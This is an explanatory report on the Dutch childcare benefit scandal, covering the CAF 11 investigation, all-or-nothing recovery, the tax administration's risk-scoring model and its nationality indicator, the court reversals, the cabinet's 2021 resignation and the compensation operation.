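Most of the letters went out in July 2014. The administration told about two-thirds of the recipients to bring their documents to a tax office in person, in the middle of the summer holidays. In the same letter, it said that payments would stop until officials had assessed the claim. The committee reports that the stop affected 244 parents, but it also reports that 30 of the 248 claims for 2014 were no longer being paid, which suggests a number closer to 216.

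The law allowed the administration to suspend an advance if it suspected an overpayment, but required it to weigh the facts of the individual case, which it had not done. An internal document shows that staff had doubts at the time, but nobody acted on them. The state secretary for finance acknowledged in written answers to the Tweede Kamer in 2019 that stopping payments in this way was unlawful.

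In one mother's case, the letter was dated 15 July, and she went to the office in Eindhoven six days later. In August the administration cut her advance for the year to €7,112, the amount for the months through August. In October it told her she had not sufficiently proved that she had paid for all the hours of care. In November it reduced her benefit to zero and demanded €7,111.

Stopping the monthly advance left some parents unable to pay the agency in full for the rest of the year. Because of that shortfall, they lost the benefit for the earlier months too under all-or-nothing recovery. Another mother had paid properly until the stop and then left €1,556 unpaid, and the administration used this to deny her the benefit.

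Officials read the documents assuming that something had to be wrong. If the first official found no fault, a senior colleague went through the file again, but nobody took the same care to check that a reported fault was real. Officials also did not ask for missing papers, because they feared that parents would fabricate them. An internal evaluation in 2016 found that staff had mainly looked for grounds to reject each claim. Donner's committee called this "institutional bias".

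Officials left only ten of the 292 claims for 2013 unchanged, and only about ten claims for 2014 continued as before. Yet in February 2015 the administration closed its case against the agency without taking criminal action.

Parents filed 471 objections. The first instructions for handling them warned staff that they could "probably grant almost nothing", but officials eventually changed 235 of the decisions at least partly in the parent's favour. In 156 of those cases, the parent still owed an average of €5,233. Officials decided half of the objections within 420 days, and the slowest took 1,105 days.

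These results do not give an error rate for CAF 11. The officials handling objections applied the same all-or-nothing rule, so they could correctly uphold a decision that reclaimed a full year's benefit over a trivial fault. Some parents had also broken the rules more seriously, for example by getting their payments back from the childminder. After objections and appeals, 539 of the 790 claims still carried a debt, totalling €2,913,263, or about €5,400 per parent per year.

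### How far the group approach spread

Government auditors identified 149 CAF investigations into childcare benefit. After 2013, 9,631 people appeared in CAF files, at most 1 per cent of those who received childcare benefit in those years. The Donner committee selected 22 investigations, involving about 1,800 parents, for closer examination. It did not assume that officials had treated everyone in the files as they had treated the CAF 11 parents, and it thought the worst treatment had occurred mainly in 2014 and 2015.

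Most of the parents who came forward after the interim report had lost money through routine enforcement, often before 2013, and had never been part of a fraud investigation. The committee therefore considered the ordinary working of the law a larger problem than excessive fraud control, which it saw as an exception. It also argued that the recoveries had been lawful as the courts then understood the law. The parliamentary committee was more critical, concluding that ministers, legislators, officials and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

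The administration says that since July 2016 it has no longer ended a benefit while still investigating whether the parent is entitled to it. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, 2024). It concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, according to *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President* (Stultiens, 2024), in which the opposition MP asked why reform was taking so long.

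### "Intent or gross negligence"

A parent who owed money could always repay it in 24 equal monthly instalments, so Amnesty International's statement that some parents could no longer pay in instalments is too broad. Those parents lost the option of a personal payment plan, which set the monthly amount according to what the family could afford.

On a debt of €12,000, the standard plan cost €500 a month. Under a personal plan, a family that could afford only €100 a month would pay €2,400 over 24 months, and the administration would then stop actively pursuing the rest. It could still deduct the balance from tax refunds and back payments of benefits for up to three more years, after which it would stop collecting permanently.

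The administration refused a personal repayment plan if it decided that the debt arose from the parent's "intent or gross negligence". This label covered carelessness as well as deceit, so it was not always a finding of fraud, but it had some of the same consequences. Parents who could not keep up with repayments of €500 a month could have their car seized or be forced to sell their home.

Officials could apply the label if a parent had not supplied requested information. In CAF 11 they had chosen not to tell parents which papers were missing, so a parent could lose the benefit, and then the payment plan, because of an incomplete file. Michigan's agency had similarly treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of deceit.

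Until 2017, the administration considered whether parents had acted with intent or gross negligence for any debt above €1,500, and after that only for debts above €10,000. The average CAF 11 debt for a single year was well above the old limit. The administration had applied the label "intent or gross negligence" in 36 CAF 11 cases that were final by 2019. Weekers testified that he had not known how quickly and how often officials used it. The Tweede Kamer's committee writes that many parents spent years in poverty as a result.

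### The savings target

In 2013 the finance ministry drew up a business case for fighting benefit fraud. The benefits department received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back every year by paying out less money in error. Its managers worked towards this target until 2019. Weekers said he knew about the business case but not that managers were using it to guide their decisions.

The government also cut the Ministry of Social Affairs' budget in advance by the amount it expected to recover. If officials found fewer overpayments than planned, the ministry would be short of money. The Donner committee thought nobody should be surprised by what happened in CAF 11, given such a target.

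The target gave managers a reason to prefer strict checks, but it does not prove that officials rejected particular claims to meet it. It also does not explain all-or-nothing recovery, which was already in use. The total CAF 11 debt was less than an eighth of one year's target.

### What officials did and what software did

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Investigating a suspected agency | Officials, following reports from health services and others |
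| Stopping payments to the agency's clients | Officials gave the order; the computer system limited how they could do it |
| Checking documents and reducing the benefit | Officials |
| Deciding objections | Officials |
| Applying the "intent or gross negligence" label | Officials |
| Selecting individual claims for extra checks, outside the group cases | A risk model; officials then checked the claims |
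| Collecting debts | Largely software |

In CAF 11, people read the files, sometimes twice, and could have reached a different decision. Their review did not protect parents, because they were told to look for faults and they read the law as allowing no lesser remedy.

Manual handling also slowed later claims. About a third of the CAF 11 parents were on lists that required an official to check any new claim before the system could pay it.

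Software still contributed to the harm. The law allowed officials to suspend an advance, but the computer system could only end it. Officials therefore revised the 2014 benefit to end on 31 August. The system still could not suspend payments when the Donner committee reported in 2019. Staff also made mistakes when scanning documents, so some of the evidence parents had handed in was missing or incomplete when officials assessed their claims.

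The collection software harmed parents more directly. Parents who objected were normally entitled to postpone payment, but the software automatically restarted collection after six months unless an official was monitoring the case. Most CAF 11 objections took longer than that, so the administration wrongly took money from some parents' wages or other benefits, and in one case wrongly sold a car. By late 2019 it had not corrected all of these mistakes.

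## The Dutch risk model: what the algorithm did and did not do

The group investigations began with suspicions about childminding agencies, but the tax administration also checked parents individually. From 2013, it chose many of these parents using its risk classification model, software that scored each childcare benefit application by how likely it was to contain an error.

Most of the public evidence about the model comes from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Its investigators questioned staff, inspected the administration's systems on two visits, and published their findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

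### How an application got its score

Most applications never reached an official. Software calculated the benefit from the details the parent had entered and drafted a decision. Once a month it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments. Before each monthly run, the administration held back a small number of drafts for officials to check, and the model helped choose them.

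Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. The training produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applications that looked more like the incorrect examples. According to the tax administration, an application could get a high total only if it scored on several indicators.

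Each month, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. The administration also said officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then took the next highest scores. Both descriptions can be true if no more than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8. Either way, officials would have had applications to check even in a month when every parent had filled in the form correctly.

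The director of the benefits department said the aim was to catch errors while the administration was still paying advances, so that parents would not face a large bill after the year ended. This was sensible, because if an official corrects an advance in March, the parent owes at most a few months' money, whereas a correction three years later can cover the whole year.

The training examples labelled "incorrect" probably came from officials' own past decisions. If so, they would have included claims rejected over a missing signature or a small unpaid sum, and a model trained on them would pick out families with untidy paperwork as readily as families who were cheating.

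### What the official was told

The official who received a selected application could not see which indicators had raised its score, and so did not know why the system had picked it. The tax administration confirmed this in writing.

The official could check the details without contacting the parent, phone them, write to ask for documents or invite them to a tax office. According to the administration, holding back a draft could delay payment of a new or changed amount, but the parent received any arrears with the first payment once an official had approved the application. Amnesty International reports a harsher consequence, an immediate stop to payments. Even a delay could be serious if it left a parent unable to pay the childcare bill, as the stopped payments had in CAF 11.

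Because officials were not shown the reasons for a high score, they could not recognise a bad one. An official who knew that a long journey to the childminder had raised the score could have asked about it and closed the file. Without that information, the official had to search the whole application for something wrong. Hiding the reasons may have kept officials from holding an indicator against a parent, but they could still see the applicant's nationality in the system they used for the check.

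The authority found unlawful discrimination in the part of the process that included human review. Because an official made the final decision in the selected cases, it concluded that the European restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply to them. It did apply the restrictions to ordinary awards, which software made alone, and found those awards lawful. The software applied conditions set by law to each applicant's details, and parents could object to the result.

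### Nationality as an indicator

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model treated a person with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The director said not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself.

The scorecard for May 2018 gave either 8 points or minus 1 for this indicator. The authority reproduced only that line, so it isn't clear how much the nine-point difference mattered compared with the other indicators.

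Nationality has some bearing on eligibility for childcare benefit, because foreign applicants must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model's nationality indicator was a poor guide to whether they were.

| Applicant | Meets the residence condition | Nationality raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without a second nationality | Yes | No |
| EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Yes |
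| EU citizen not registered | No | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen with a valid residence permit | Yes | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen without a permit | No | Yes |

A Polish parent registered in Rotterdam therefore had a higher score than a Dutch neighbour with an otherwise identical application, although both met the condition. The authority pointed out that the administration could have used an indicator combining nationality with registration or residence status, which would have predicted entitlement better and relied less on nationality. Because that alternative existed, the authority found the existing indicator unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found the indicator discriminatory, because foreign applicants were more likely to face a check and the administration could not justify the difference.

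The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. The authority could confirm its use only from March 2016 onward, because nobody had documented the earlier training. The indicator was dropped in October 2018, after training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The administration attributed this change to better public information and an improved application form, and did not mention fairness in its explanation.

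### The investigation and the fines

The authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits department acknowledged that this had been incorrect or incomplete. *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, published by the trade publication Nextens, quotes the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that the administration had misled investigators several times.

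The authority found three violations, only one of which involved the model. Another was that the administration had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. Its system still held dual nationalities for 1.4 million people in May 2018, though not all of them were Dutch or had applied for childcare benefit.

The remaining violation was the use of nationality data to search for organised fraud. In July 2013 an official asked for a monthly list of the nationalities of everyone applying for benefits, to see whether any group had become more active. When officials received a tip about a childcare provider, they also looked up its clients' nationalities, on the theory that a group with much in common might be organised.

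In two cases in 2014, officials went further and selected applicants by nationality, using software to retrieve the details of 6,047 Ghanaians and 363 Bulgarians. In their report on the Ghanaian search, the officials wrote that they had found no link between nationality and abuse, and that a shared location was a more likely explanation. The authority called the two searches extremely improper, a harsher judgement than it passed on the model.

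According to the trade magazine Computable, the authority fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax administration, €2.75 million in December 2021 for the three violations. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary told parliament that she had endorsed the authority's findings in 2020.

Many accounts of the scandal confuse the model, which ranked applications by their similarity to past errors, with the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a blacklist to which tax officials added people they suspected of fraud. About 270,000 people were on the blacklist, many because of their taxes rather than a benefit. The data protection authority investigated the FSV separately and fined the tax administration a further €3.7 million for it in April 2022.

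### Was it racial profiling?

The authority found discrimination based on nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. It could not establish that the administration had meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or that it could have foreseen that its use of nationality would have that effect.

Amnesty International went further and called the model racial profiling. It argued that including nationality reflected the assumptions that people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud and that it was acceptable to judge individuals by the behaviour of others in their group. It added that minority families also often had low incomes, so policies that were hard on poor families put them at a double disadvantage.

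The way the administration trained the model weakens part of this argument. Training removed the indicator once it stopped predicting errors, which suggests that its points came from past applications rather than from a designer's opinion of foreigners. But somebody chose to include nationality instead of residence status, which the law required. Past applications can also carry earlier prejudice. If officials had checked foreign parents more closely, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes, and the model would have given them higher risk scores.

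Amnesty also criticised the model as a self-learning "black box" that could change how it worked without programmers making the changes. The scorecards suggest instead that the administration retrained the model from time to time, and that each training produced a list of indicators and points that staff could read. The administration could have used these lists to give officials and parents the reasons for a high score, but it did not.

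### Low incomes

In November 2021 the newspaper Trouw reported that a low income also raised an applicant's risk score. The income indicator probably affected far more families than the nationality indicator, since most parents who receive childcare benefit are Dutch and many have modest incomes.

The tax administration had a financial reason to look at poorer families first. Their benefits are the largest, so an error in their applications costs the state more. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the government-appointed Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, describes the administration's rule of thumb at the time as "high benefit, high risk". The rule mainly affected people on the lowest incomes.

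A large benefit makes an error more expensive, but it doesn't make the parent more likely to have made one. It also makes a mistaken accusation more harmful, because a family that depends on the state for nearly all of its childcare costs can least afford to wait for the money or pay it back.

### How much of the harm the model can explain

In its report's chapter on scope, Amnesty calls the risk model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. Some accounts put the algorithm at the centre, saying that it singled out poor and foreign parents and that the state then ruined them. Amnesty's summary can give the same impression, because it describes the model and the pressure to recover money, and then says that a national scandal followed "as a result".

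The journalist Jesse Frederik, who wrote the 2021 book *Zo hadden we het niet bedoeld* about the scandal, is among those who reject the first account. They believe that the law, the group investigations and the courts ruined families, and that the model only partly explains who was checked.

The number of parents the model selected would help settle this. The authority established how long the nationality indicator was in use but did not say how many applicants it affected. At 100 applications a month, officials would have received 1,200 a year, or roughly 8,400 from 2013 to 2019. The number of families would have been lower because the model could select the same parent more than once. Fewer still would have been harmed, because officials approved some of the applications. The estimate would be too low only if more than 100 applications a month often scored above 0.8.

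About 90,000 people had to return €10,000 or more. Even if the 8,400 selections had all been different people in that group, they would make up only about 9 per cent of it. Many of the parents who later came forward had lost their money before 2013, when the model did not yet exist.

The group investigations also do not seem to have started with the model. The tax administration told the authority that after receiving a tip, investigators sometimes checked whether many of an agency's clients had high scores, but did not use the scores to choose cases. The tax administration is a weak source for this because it had already misled the authority about nationality. But at least one investigation, CAF 11, began with concerns from municipal health services.

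The model may have mattered more among parents whom officials checked individually after 2013. If officials had rejected every application the model sent them, it would have accounted for up to 1,200, or 43 per cent, of the roughly 2,800 people a year whose benefit the administration reduced to zero. The real share was surely much smaller, but it could still have been large enough to affect which families got into trouble.

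Most of the financial ruin came from the all-or-nothing recovery rule, not the model, and on this point Frederik's side has the stronger case. The parents in CAF 11 would have lost their benefit even without the model, and officials would have found other ways to choose individual parents. If the recovery rule had not been all-or-nothing, the model would still have singled out foreign applicants unfairly, but a parent who lacked proof of one small payment would have had to repay only a small part of the benefit.

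The discrimination still matters. The Staatscommissie cites a 2022 study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found that the administration's methods were more likely to severely affect people with a foreign background. The model can explain only some of this difference, because officials also searched by nationality and many of the families had low incomes. Fixing the model would not have removed those other causes.

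### The call for a halt

The government set up the Staatscommissie in 2022, partly because of the childcare benefit scandal. On 7 May 2026 the commission urged the government to stop its existing data-driven profiling and to limit any further spread of the practice. The commission used the term to mean selecting or grouping citizens by characteristics or behaviour that agencies derive from data, often to look for fraud.

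The commission worried that such systems can be self-confirming. If officials concentrate their checks on one group, they find more violations there, and the new records seem to justify still more checks. Several agencies may also single out the same people, so that a family faces repeated suspicion even if each agency considers its own model acceptable.

The commission argued that the law does too little to protect those people. Agencies largely decide for themselves whether their profiling is lawful, and citizens often do not know that an agency has profiled them or why. The public register of government algorithms is incomplete. The commission also argued that removing bias from a model by technical means would not be enough, because treating some citizens as suspects is a political choice that agencies too often present as technical.

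The commission recommended checking either everyone or a random sample. With about 583,000 households receiving childcare benefit, 1,200 random checks a year would give each household roughly a one in 500 chance of being checked, whatever its income or nationality. Random checks will find fewer errors than a model that works well, but the commission replied that agencies often cannot show that their profiling works better than random checks.

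The tax administration could have tested the model quite easily by mixing some randomly chosen applications with those the model selected and comparing how many errors officials found in each group. The officials did not know why they received a case, so they would not have known which applications were chosen at random.

Selecting parents at random would have made the checks fairer but no less harsh, because a parent with a small gap in the paperwork would still have lost a year's benefit.

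The commission said that if the government rejected its main advice, agencies should have to show in advance that a system does not discriminate, and keep monitoring it.

The commission repeated the call to stop in its final report in June 2026, according to Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026). In *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), an MP asked the government to carry out the recommendations. Amnesty had asked in 2021 for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in such scores, but now wanted governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether, as Van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (2026). In October the government was still planning its response to the final report, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026).

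## The Dutch courts, the cabinet's resignation and the compensation

Parents could appeal when the tax administration reclaimed their childcare benefit, but those who could not prove part of their costs usually lost. From 2011 until October 2019, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the final court for these cases, allowed the administration to reclaim the entire benefit from these parents. The administration could therefore tell its critics that the highest court agreed with it.

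### How the judges arrived at full repayment

Judges rarely explain their rulings outside the courtroom, but Van Ettekoven (2021) did so in *Tussen wet en recht* after parliament criticised the division he chaired. By his account, the court had reasoned in two steps.

The Childcare Act did not make clear what should happen when a later check showed that a parent had broken one of its rules. The judges therefore considered what government and parliament had intended, and concluded that even a small mistake was meant to end the parent's entire entitlement. Article 26 of the general law on income-related benefits then required the administration to reclaim the whole advance.

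Van Ettekoven concedes that the judges could have read the Childcare Act differently in 2011. If the judges had held that parents remained entitled to benefit for the costs they could prove, article 26 would have required parents to repay only the rest.

After choosing the strict reading, the judges saw few ways to soften it. The Dutch constitution forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional, and this law had no hardship clause. Under the doctrine of the time, judges could not apply the principle of proportionality where a statute left the administration no choice. They also regarded recovery as the correction of an overpayment, so parents did not get the protections that apply to fines. In July 2018 the court ruled against a mother who had claimed for her two daughters' after-school care, holding that recovery did not interfere with her right to family life (Barkhuysen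 and Van Emmerik, 2019).

Van Ettekoven also argues that widespread fraud made the strict reading understandable, and gives the Bulgarian gang as an example. That case came to light two years after the court adopted its approach and did not involve childcare benefit. His other example, abuse of childcare benefit, is more relevant, but it doesn't explain why an honest parent with one missing receipt had to repay as much as a cheat.

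### The reversal of 2019

In April 2019 the court ruled for one of the CAF 11 families, whose payments the administration had stopped during its investigation of a childminding agency. According to Nextens, the administration had rejected the family's benefit for the whole of 2013 over a payment gap of €115. It had rejected the benefit for 2014 over bills that the family could not pay once the benefit had stopped. The court ordered the administration to pay the benefit for both years.

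This ruling left the general rule in place. Officials then advised the state secretary for finance against searching the existing law for a way to grant the other CAF 11 claims. They thought the law left very little room for this, and warned that such a step would affect the basic principles of the benefit system.

In two rulings on 23 October 2019, the court held that the same statutes left room for discretion. One allowed the administration to base the benefit on the part of the costs a parent had paid. The other, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotate, required it to weigh the parent's interests before deciding how much to reclaim. The government adopted its proportional rule that December, telling the Tweede Kamer that it was doing so to carry out the rulings.

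Van Ettekoven gives seven reasons why the change took so long, several of which concern what the judges knew. They heard only about 100 childcare benefit cases a year, while 630,000 parents received the benefit in 2018. Many of the cases before 2015 involved fraud. The judges did not learn until 2017, from the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council, how much damage reclaiming the benefit was doing beyond the cases they heard. He also says that legal scholars and the lower courts, except Rotterdam's, had offered little opposition.

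From 2015 the judges softened the rule slightly and encouraged settlements during hearings. But a parent who settled usually withdrew the appeal, so there was no published ruling for other parents to use. The judges also waited for politicians to change the law. When this didn't happen, they adopted a new reading of article 26, which he calls an emergency measure because it was hard to reconcile with the article's wording.

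The small number of cases may explain why the judges underestimated the scale of the problem, but not why they ruled as they did. In the 2018 case where a parent was about 1 per cent short, the judges did not need national statistics to see that full repayment was disproportionate.

In January 2021 Van Ettekoven, the court's chair, wrote that the judges could have changed course earlier. The court's own review, Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), followed in November and drew on interviews with parents, lawyers, judges and the administration's representatives. It concluded that the judges could and should have changed course earlier, and included an apology. It still found it appropriate to require full repayment from parents who could prove none of their payments.

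The review also found that from about 2015 the same division had examined government decisions more critically in disputes over gas extraction, motorways and fines, but not in cases about all-or-nothing recovery. This weakens the argument that judges of the period simply deferred to the state. The review recommended that judges question more closely the information that agencies give them, and investigate the facts themselves when a citizen faces a much stronger opponent.

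The new approach has lasted, and in June 2022 the court again found full recovery disproportionate (Jongkind and Drahmann, 2022). Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues credit the 2019 rulings with returning proportionality to the centre of Dutch debate about how the state should treat citizens (*De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*).

### The warnings of 2017

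Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, warned her managers in a March 2017 memo that the administration had acted reprehensibly towards these parents, and advised it to compensate them. The Council of State had shortly before ruled against the administration in an earlier CAF 11 case. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020.

The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, came to a similar view. In August 2017 he published *Geen powerplay maar fairplay* ("no power play but fair play"), which criticised the group approach in CAF 11 and urged the administration to compensate the families. The administration continued to fight them in court. Nextens reports that almost two years later, after the ruling of April 2019, he had to ask the state secretary again for a solution for the families, by then 235 of them.

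The administration received the same advice from its own lawyer and an independent investigator within five months. Following it would have helped the CAF 11 families years earlier but would not have ended all-or-nothing recovery, which affected far more people and the court still supported.

### The people who pursued the files

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the childminding agency in CAF 11, represented many of the parents who used it. Their cases gave the Ombudsman and members of parliament evidence that the administration had not volunteered. Two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, questioned ministers for years. Leijten belonged to the opposition Socialist Party, but Omtzigt's Christian Democrats were in government, so ministers could not easily dismiss the questions as an opposition campaign. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws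 obtained and published internal documents.

After the Rotterdam court ruled in another childcare benefit case in July 2019, the MPs Leijten, Omtzigt and Farid Azarkan questioned the government before its deadline to appeal had passed, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance.

Parents who asked for their files late that year received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. In December 2019 the state secretary for finance, Menno Snel, resigned after parliament lost confidence in his handling of the affair. In July 2020 parliament set up a committee to question those responsible under oath.

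### "Unprecedented injustice"

The committee presented *Ongekend onrecht* on 17 December 2020, less than six months after it started work. Its chair, Chris van Dam, was a Christian Democrat. In his speech at the presentation, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), Van Dam listed members from eight parliamentary groups, including three of the four governing parties.

The parliamentary committee blamed the administration, the ministers, parliament and the courts. In a passage Van Ettekoven quotes, it wrote that judges had for years helped to maintain a harsh practice the law did not require, and that parents had never stood a chance. He objected that the committee had overlooked how hard it is to do justice under a mandatory statute. His objection is somewhat persuasive for article 26, but less so for the Childcare Act, which he agrees the judges could have read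 differently from the start.

The committee also found that the information ministers gave parliament had often been late, incomplete or wrong. This was politically dangerous because the Dutch constitution requires ministers to give parliament the information it asks for, and MPs need it to hold ministers to account.

In the *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020), sent on 22 December, two state secretaries called the committee's findings shocking. Pressure on the cabinet grew over the next three weeks, and it resigned on 15 January 2021.

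### Why the cabinet fell

Mark Rutte had been prime minister since 2010, leading three successive coalitions, so he could not blame a predecessor for most of what had happened. The ministers and state secretaries involved came from several parties. Frans Weekers and Eric Wiebes belonged to Rutte's own liberal party, the VVD, Snel to D66, and Lodewijk Asscher to Labour, which had governed with the VVD until 2017. Snel had already resigned, and the resignation of one more minister would not have addressed the report's criticism of the whole system.

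Asscher, a former minister who by then led the opposition Labour Party, stepped down on 14 January. His resignation made it harder for ministers still in office to avoid personal consequences. Parliament was due to debate the report the following week, and some opposition parties were preparing to vote against the cabinet.

The cabinet resigned two months before the election set for 17 March, so the four coalition parties gave up far less than they would have with three years left. Resigning let them take collective responsibility, avoid a damaging vote and remain in office as caretakers, which they argued was necessary during the pandemic. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation was insincere.

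### What the resignation changed

Wiebes, then minister for economic affairs, left at once, but most of the others stayed. When parliament returned to the report, Rutte answered its questions as caretaker prime minister, according to the minutes in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*. His party won the March election. After long negotiations the same four parties formed another government in January 2022, again under Rutte, who remained prime minister until July 2024.

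A photographer captured notes suggesting that coalition negotiators had discussed a "position elsewhere" for Omtzigt, an MP who had done much to expose the scandal. Rutte denied having raised the subject, then had to admit that he had. He narrowly survived a vote of no confidence.

The fairer recovery rule and the promise of compensation came before the cabinet's resignation and did not result from it. The court and the government had replaced all-or-nothing recovery in 2019, and the cabinet announced a minimum payment of €30,000 in December 2020. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) shows that the cabinet sent parliament the decree for this payment, along with its formal response to the committee, on the day it resigned. The resignation amounted to a public admission that the failure went beyond one department. Four days later, in *Motie van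 de leden Omtzigt en Van Dam* (2021), the two MPs asked for a state commission to examine how well the rule of law was working more generally.

The second parliamentary inquiry's 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), covered fraud policy in social security as well as the childcare benefit. It concluded that all three branches of the state had failed people. Parliament and successive cabinets had made laws too harsh for ordinary mistakes, agencies had enforced them without enough regard for basic rights, and the courts had given people too little protection.

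### The €30,000 payment

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) counts 69,577 applicants by 31 December 2025, of whom the government had recognised 43,753 (about 63 per cent) as victims.

A recognised parent receives 25 per cent of the amount they were wrongly deprived of, plus €500 for every six months the problem lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000. For example, a parent who wrongly lost €8,000 and whose problem lasted ten years would qualify for €2,000 plus €10,000. Even with the original €8,000 added, the total would be only €20,000, so the parent would receive the €30,000 minimum.

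| Award after the full assessment | Parents |
|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

Parents received about €40,400 on average. Six in ten received no more than the minimum, so the government could pay many of them after a quick first check, before it had examined their cases in detail. But this check missed many eligible parents. The government told parliament in March 2026 that it had turned down 14,805 parents at this stage and recognised them only after the full assessment (*Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). They make up about a third of all recognised parents.

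Some of the errors may have favoured applicants. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the report and adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings.

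The Ministry of Finance rejected this in a letter of 3 July. Part of the dispute is about parents who lost their benefit because they had supposedly not answered a request for documents. If the state could not show that it had sent the request, this could count in the parent's favour. The ministry has records of outgoing mail, but it argued that these prove only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. To settle the question, it would have to reassess every case, which it refuses to do because it promised parents certainty.

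NRC's figure is therefore an estimate that nobody is likely to test, but it would cover nearly half of the recognised parents. The 43,753 recognitions are not a count of parents whom the administration falsely accused of fraud, because the scheme also covers parents who lost money in other ways and gave applicants the benefit of the doubt.

### Cost and delay

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government had budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent had gone to the €30,000 payments and the awards after full assessment. The operation also pays off parents' debts, compensates children and former partners, funds help from municipalities and employs a staff that peaked at more than 2,300 full-time posts. The budget is more than two and a half times what the administration reclaimed from all parents in the benefit's first fifteen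 years, and much of that money was rightly reclaimed.

By the end of 2025 the government had finished nearly all the full assessments, but 8,703 objections were still undecided. Judges had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. Parents could claim a penalty payment for such delays. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive.

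The slowest part is compensation for losses above the standard amounts, such as a lost home or business. More than 20,000 parents had applied for it by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000. The committee that originally handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, so the government moved parents to two faster routes. One, MijnHerstel, uses fixed amounts for different kinds of damage. The other belongs to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, and starts from the parent's own account of what happened.

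The government aims to compensate every parent by the end of 2027. In September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), SGH was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675. It had about 7,250 open claims in July, which would take two years to complete at 300 a month, even if no new ones arrived.

Since the summer of 2026, parents whose losses exceed the fixed amounts have been able to ask for an individual calculation. They must make a plausible case that the benefit problem caused the damage, and show how large it was. This may require paperwork from more than a decade ago, even from families who lost their benefit because they could not produce old paperwork.

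Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is the state secretary in charge of the compensation operation. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to set clearer steps and deadlines for the help that municipalities give parents. The bill would also put parents abroad on the same terms (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

### Children taken into care

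In October 2021 Statistics Netherlands reported that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020. Later counts exceeded 2,000, partly because the government had recognised more parents as affected. Many people took these figures to be the number of children separated from their families because of the scandal.

The counts cannot show whether the scandal made children more likely to be taken into care, because they include every child placed in care from a recognised family, whatever the reason. Affected parents were more likely than others to be poor or raising children alone, and such families have more contact with child protection services in any case. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 in every 100 affected families had a child taken into care, against 1 in 100 of all Dutch families. If the rate was also 4 in 100 among unaffected families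 in similar circumstances, the fourfold difference would be no evidence that the scandal had increased the risk.

In November 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared families affected by the scandal with similar families who were not. The affected families faced child protection measures more often than the general population, but the researchers found no evidence that the benefit problems had made such measures more likely.

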